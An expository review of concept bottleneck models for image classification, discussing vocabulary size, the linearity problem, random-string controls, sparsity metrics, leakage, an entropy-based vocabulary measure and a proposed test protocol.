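The conflict isn't inevitable, since AnyBottle's full selection method produced smaller sets than random choice, and the regions that most activated each concept resembled each other more (0.36 against 0.27 on a consistency score). AnyBottle selects from patterns already in the image features, while LaBo selects from sentences that CLIP may not represent well. But a pattern can be consistent without having an accurate name, so the consistency score doesn't measure the same thing as LaBo's ratings.

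### Small or complete

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded from experiments with people that explanations become much less useful beyond about 32 concepts. LaBo exceeds this limit with 50 concepts per class, while ReCBM's sets for single species are usually well below it. AnyBottle also needs only a few concepts for an easy photograph.

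A larger vocabulary is still useful to someone who wants to correct the model. If "crest" and "red breast" nearly always occur together in the training data, a method that selects for accuracy needs only one of them. If it drops "crest", a person who sees that a bird has no crest has no score to change. Small vocabularies can also encourage leakage, as incomplete ones did in Parisini and colleagues' experiments.

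It is hard to say what a complete vocabulary would contain. Shi and colleagues generated concepts for CIFAR-100 five times with the same prompts and measured the overlap between each pair of lists, counting phrases with similar meanings as matches. The average Jaccard index was 0.48, so even a full list is only one sample of the concepts the language model could have generated.

ReCBM reconstructs omitted concepts from the ones it predicts, so it needs fewer direct predictions while keeping the full vocabulary. Reconstruction works best for concepts that follow reliably from the others, but the reconstructed values of those concepts add the least information about the individual photograph.

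## Testing whether the vocabulary matters

Replacing carefully selected concepts with useless ones often doesn't make a CBM much less accurate. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built two CBMs for ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. One used random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as concepts, and the other used words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". Both models classified more than 85% of the photographs correctly.

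### Two linear layers make one

Let a be the list of d features that an image network computes for a photograph. In Label-free CBM and many later models, the concept scores are c = W_c a, where each row of the matrix W_c holds the weights for one concept. The label head then multiplies the scores by its own matrix, W_f. The class scores are therefore

W_f (W_c a) = (W_f W_c) a

plus constants. The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, so the whole model is one linear classifier of the features. Standardising the scores only rescales them and adds constants. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

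For example, suppose an image has two features, a₁ and a₂, and the best score for "cardinal" is 3a₁ − a₂. The model's two concepts are random strings, with scores a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. If the label head gives them weights of 1 and 2, the result is (a₁ + a₂) + 2(a₁ − a₂) = 3a₁ − a₂, which is the best score. An explanation would then attribute the prediction to two meaningless concepts.

The label head can reproduce any linear classifier of the features if W_c has d independent rows, meaning that none of these rows is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least d concepts. Tapli and colleagues' random vocabulary of 2,500 strings was large enough for ResNet-50, which computes 2,048 features. But more phrases don't always provide more independent scores. If CLIP's embeddings have 512 entries, 10,000 phrases give at most 512 independent CLIP scores.

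Fewer than d concepts can be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that if the features vary in only m independent directions, m random concepts allow exact recovery. Even below that number, much of the information survives. Srivastava and colleagues prove that with k random concepts, the average squared error in reproducing a classifier with weights w is at most

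λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

for k below d, and zero from there on. λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve this bound. Classification can recover sooner than the bound suggests, because the class scores only need to come out in the right order.

The concept scores in a linear model may still be correct. A linear layer can detect red wings if the features contain that information, but the model's accuracy can't show whether the layer is detecting them.

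### Earlier experiments with random words

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3's descriptions of birds with "concepts" made of one to five random English words. With 512 concepts, classification on the CUB bird dataset was as accurate using the random words as using the descriptions. The random words were still competitive at 256 concepts, but their accuracy dropped sharply at 64.

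The researchers also tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". These did worse than random words when the vocabulary was large, but better when it was small. The phrases have similar embeddings, so adding more of them provides little new information. But even a few describe something that differs between birds, which random words may not.

Yan and colleagues suggested that random words work because their embeddings are nearly at right angles to each other. CLIP's text embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so their angles are much smaller, but the argument holds as long as the embeddings are independent.

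In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) classified images without training a label head, by comparing them with prompts that contain the class name. Earlier work had added GPT-3's descriptions to these prompts, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and averaged the similarities. Roth, Kim and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and characters and found that these worked equally well. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 58.57% with random text, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 57.34% with the class name alone.

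This result doesn't show that random concepts can identify a class, because every prompt still included the class name. In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) therefore kept the class name in one prompt and removed it from all the others. Random strings then didn't improve accuracy, but well-chosen descriptions did. On CUB, accuracy was 51.8% with up to 13 GPT-3 descriptions per class and 53.8% with five descriptions chosen to separate the most similar candidate classes.

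Random strings are useless in this test because there is no label head to train. In a CBM, training the label head finds weights that turn arbitrary scores into a good classifier.

### Comparing models at the same sparsity

A CBM with sparse weights is still linear, but the sparsity limits what the label head can recover. In the example with two features, suppose the head may use only one concept per class. No multiple of a₁ + a₂ or a₁ − a₂ equals 3a₁ − a₂, so neither random string is enough, but a concept whose score was 3a₁ − a₂ would be. Under this limit, accuracy depends on how well individual concepts suit the classes.

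Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in the label head. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5. The random layer has between 512 and 4,096 untrained "concepts" with random weights.

| Image network and dataset | Random layer | Label-free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 88.6% |
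| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 56.5% | 44.8% | 65.7% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, CUB | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | – | 73.2% |
| ResNet-18, CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | – | 75.8% |

With CLIP's features, the sparsity limit separates real concepts from random ones fairly well. It fails to do so in the last row, where the random layer beats Label-free CBM by 15 points. The ResNet-18 used there had already been trained to recognise the 200 species, so its features probably separate them so cleanly that a few random combinations are enough to tell them apart. A low NEC therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy depends on the concepts' meanings.

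Very different models can also have the same NEC. Yan and colleagues' method uses a dense label head, so at an NEC of 5 it has only five concepts in total for 200 species, whereas the random layer can use a different five of its 512 for each species. This helps explain why Yan and colleagues' method, at 3.6%, does far worse than the random layer on CUB.

Limiting the weights during training makes short explanations more complete. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class in several CUB models. This changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, but only 0.1% of VLG-CBM's. The comparison favours VLG-CBM, because it was the only model trained to use about five concepts per class.

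NEC is too strict for tasks with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts, even if the members of a class look very different. De Santis and colleagues propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts concepts for each decision. It is the smallest number of concepts that account for a set share, usually 95%, of the absolute contributions to a class score, averaged over images and classes.

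Suppose five concepts contribute 3, 1, −0.8, 0.15 and −0.05. Their absolute values add up to 5, and the largest three add up to 4.8, or 96%, so the NCC is 3. Since contributions depend on the zero point of the scores, De Santis and colleagues standardise the scores first.

### Random words with informative labels

De Santis and colleagues gave VLG-CBM random words as concepts and ran its full training procedure on CUB. The model matched the original network's accuracy of about 77% while using only one or two concepts per decision. NCC exposed this problem, which the random layer does not reveal.

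This happens because VLG-CBM's detector searches each photograph only for the concepts listed for that photograph's class. If a random word is listed only for cardinals, a network that learns to predict the word has practically learned to recognise cardinals. Sparsity can't prevent this, because a single such concept is enough to identify the class.

De Santis and colleagues then had the detector search every photograph for every concept. Accuracy fell considerably for both real and random words, and again depended on how many concepts the model could use. Real words were slightly better than random ones when explanations were short. The researchers estimate that this correction would take about 300 GPU-days on ImageNet.

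De Santis and colleagues' own model, M-CBM, did clearly better with real concepts than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the difference largely disappeared at 10 or more. Even with few concepts, the model performed far above chance with random words, so they conclude that controlling NCC reduces leakage without eliminating it.

### A non-linear concept encoder

Tapli and colleagues try to solve the linearity problem by changing the architecture. Their framework, CBM-Suite, computes the concept scores with two linear layers and a ReLU between them. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the layers no longer collapse into one matrix. The encoder learns to match the scores a vision-language model gives each concept, and a linear label head predicts the class.

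On ImageNet100, replacing relevant concepts with random strings now lowered accuracy by about 25 points but hardly affected a linear model. Results with random strings also varied more across ten training runs.

The ReLU reduced accuracy with relevant concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%. To recover some of the lost accuracy, Tapli and colleagues also use distillation, which trains the label head to imitate a linear classifier that uses the image features directly and reaches 91.3%. This raises the non-linear model's accuracy to about 85.5%. Distillation doesn't change the concept scores, but it rewards the label head for extracting whatever class information they contain. The authors say that distilled models still need testing for leakage.

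A non-linear encoder doesn't guarantee that each score measures the concept it is named after. After a 25-point drop, the model with random strings still classifies about 60% of the photographs correctly, when guessing would give 1%. Schmalwasser and colleagues also prove that a reversible non-linear step, such as the tanh function, doesn't remove the information. A flexible label head can undo the step and recover the original features. ReLU isn't reversible in the same way, and a linear head can't exactly undo a non-linear step, but neither fact ensures that the scores match their names.

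Tapli and colleagues' encoder is trained to imitate cosine similarities from SAIL, another vision-language model. For a fixed phrase, cosine similarity is a linear function of SAIL's image embedding scaled to length 1. If the encoder imitated SAIL perfectly and there were enough independent strings, the label head could recover any linear classifier of that embedding, and random strings would work well again. Part of the 25-point drop probably occurs because the encoder can't accurately predict SAIL's scores for random strings from ResNet features, so a better encoder might make the vocabulary matter less.

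The explanations contain errors too. The supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* lists the top five concepts for several classes, using the best combination of models for each dataset. Many fit, such as "a yellow head" for the blue-winged warbler. But the list for the cactus wren, a brown and white bird, includes "a large, green head".

### Replacing the label head with a fixed rule

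A trained label head can compensate for wrong concept scores, so Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced it with a fixed rule, which can't. The rule maps each combination of true concepts to one of 36 classes. They used Elements, a set of computer-generated images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. If the concept scores are accurate, the rule should work as well as a trained head. The table compares concept layers trained in several ways.

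| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, but for very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP scores | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 scores | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO detections | 85% | 100% | 4% |

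Class accuracy with a trained head is nearly perfect in every row, so it does not reflect any of the failures. Concept accuracy can also be misleading. Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts, but answering "no" is usually right when most concepts are absent from an image.

Random mistakes in the labels do little harm because they average out during training. But the concept layer learns consistent mistakes, because the image features predict them. This happens, for example, if a labelling model applies the label "boat" to every image that contains water. Grounding DINO was trained mainly on natural images, so these results for simple shapes on a white background probably exaggerate its problems with photographs of birds.

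### The entropy of a vocabulary

Training a model for every candidate vocabulary is slow. CBM-Suite therefore includes a measure that needs no CBM:

1. Compute a vision-language model's score for every concept on an image, and standardise the scores.
2. Keep the 100 highest scores.
3. Turn them into shares p₁ to p₁₀₀ that add up to 1, using the softmax.
4. Compute the entropy H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₀₀ ln p₁₀₀) and average it over the images.

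A class-level version first averages each concept's scores over the images in a class, then applies steps 2 to 4. In both versions, a low value means that a few concepts stand out, which Tapli and colleagues take as a sign that the vocabulary is suitable. Some invented examples illustrate the scale.

| The 100 scores | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All equal | ln 100 = 4.61 |
| One is 5 higher than the other 99 | 2.51 |
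| Ten are 3 higher than the other 90 | 3.60 |
| Fifty are 3 higher than the other 50 | 4.10 |

The supplement reports per-image values of the measure for four vision-language models. The relevant concepts come from GPT-3 for ImageNet100 and Places365, and from the human annotations for CUB.

| Dataset | Vocabulary | CLIP | SAIL | FLAIR | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | Relevant | 4.479 | 3.660 | 4.545 | 4.494 |
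| | Roman law | 4.480 | 4.504 | 4.511 | 4.534 |
| | Random strings | 4.555 | 4.565 | 4.565 | 4.522 |
| CUB | Relevant | 4.456 | 4.305 | 4.459 | 4.463 |
| | Roman law | 4.422 | 4.491 | 4.533 | 4.534 |
| | Random strings | 4.542 | 4.553 | 4.577 | 4.491 |
| Places365 | Relevant | 4.482 | 3.077 | 4.534 | 4.512 |
| | Roman law | 4.472 | 4.505 | 4.531 | 4.539 |
| | Random strings | 4.557 | 4.566 | 4.563 | 4.600 |

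Only SAIL shows the clear separation between relevant and irrelevant concepts that the supplement describes. In four of the 12 comparisons, including CUB with CLIP, the Roman law vocabulary scores better than the relevant one.

The results per class are similar. With SAIL, relevant concepts score 3.738 on ImageNet100, 4.383 on CUB and 2.889 on Places365, compared with about 4.5 for Roman law. With the other three models, the differences are small, and Roman law does better in two of the nine comparisons. The CUB values for these three models are identical per image and per class, which suggests a copying error.

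The size of the vocabulary also affects the entropy. If the standardised scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the entropy would be about 4.51 for 2,500 concepts and 4.42 for 370. In a smaller vocabulary, the top 100 concepts make up a larger part of the list, so their scores differ more. This gap of about 0.09 is larger than most of the entropy differences between relevant concepts and Roman law concepts outside the SAIL column.

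In another test, Tapli and colleagues added random strings to CUB's attributes until they made up a quarter of the vocabulary. They then removed the concepts whose removal lowered the entropy most. According to the supplement, 17.9% of the removed concepts were random strings, compared with 13.7% with random removal. But random removal should give about 25%, so the figures may instead be the share of all the random strings that each method removed. Either way, the advantage over random removal is small.

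The measure is based on the assumption that good explanations are sparse, so it penalises concepts that many classes share. For example, suppose two vocabularies each have 100 concepts with perfect yes-or-no scores, standardised separately for each concept. In the first, each concept appears in half of the images, so a typical image shows 50 concepts. In the second, each appears in a tenth of the images, so a typical image shows ten. The entropies are 4.28 and 3.39, so the measure rates the second vocabulary much better, even though each of its concepts provides only 0.47 bits of information about the image, compared with a full bit for each concept in the first. A vocabulary of shared features such as "red breast" can therefore describe the birds correctly and still score almost as badly as noise.

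Low entropy also doesn't show that the highest-scoring concepts are visible in the image, because "tail" can score far above the other concepts even when the cat's tail is out of frame.

### A test protocol

These results support the following test of a CBM and its vocabulary:

1. Train a linear classifier directly on the image features. If a CBM with two linear layers merely comes close to its accuracy, that is no evidence for the vocabulary.
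2. Repeat the CBM's whole training procedure, including automatic annotation, with random strings and with real words from an unrelated field. Use vocabularies of the same size and several random draws. An untrained random layer isn't a sufficient control, because it can't reveal labels that depend on the class.
3. Compare the real and random vocabularies at several levels of sparsity, such as 5, 10 and 30 concepts per decision. The evidence is the difference between them, although a vocabulary of class names would also beat random strings.
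4. Check the scores against image-level labels within single classes, including images in which the concept is absent.
5. Replace the trained label head with a fixed rule, or with a head trained on true concept labels. On CUB, a CBM that reaches 75% also needs an explanation for exceeding the 37.5% reference from the audit by Saralajew and colleagues.
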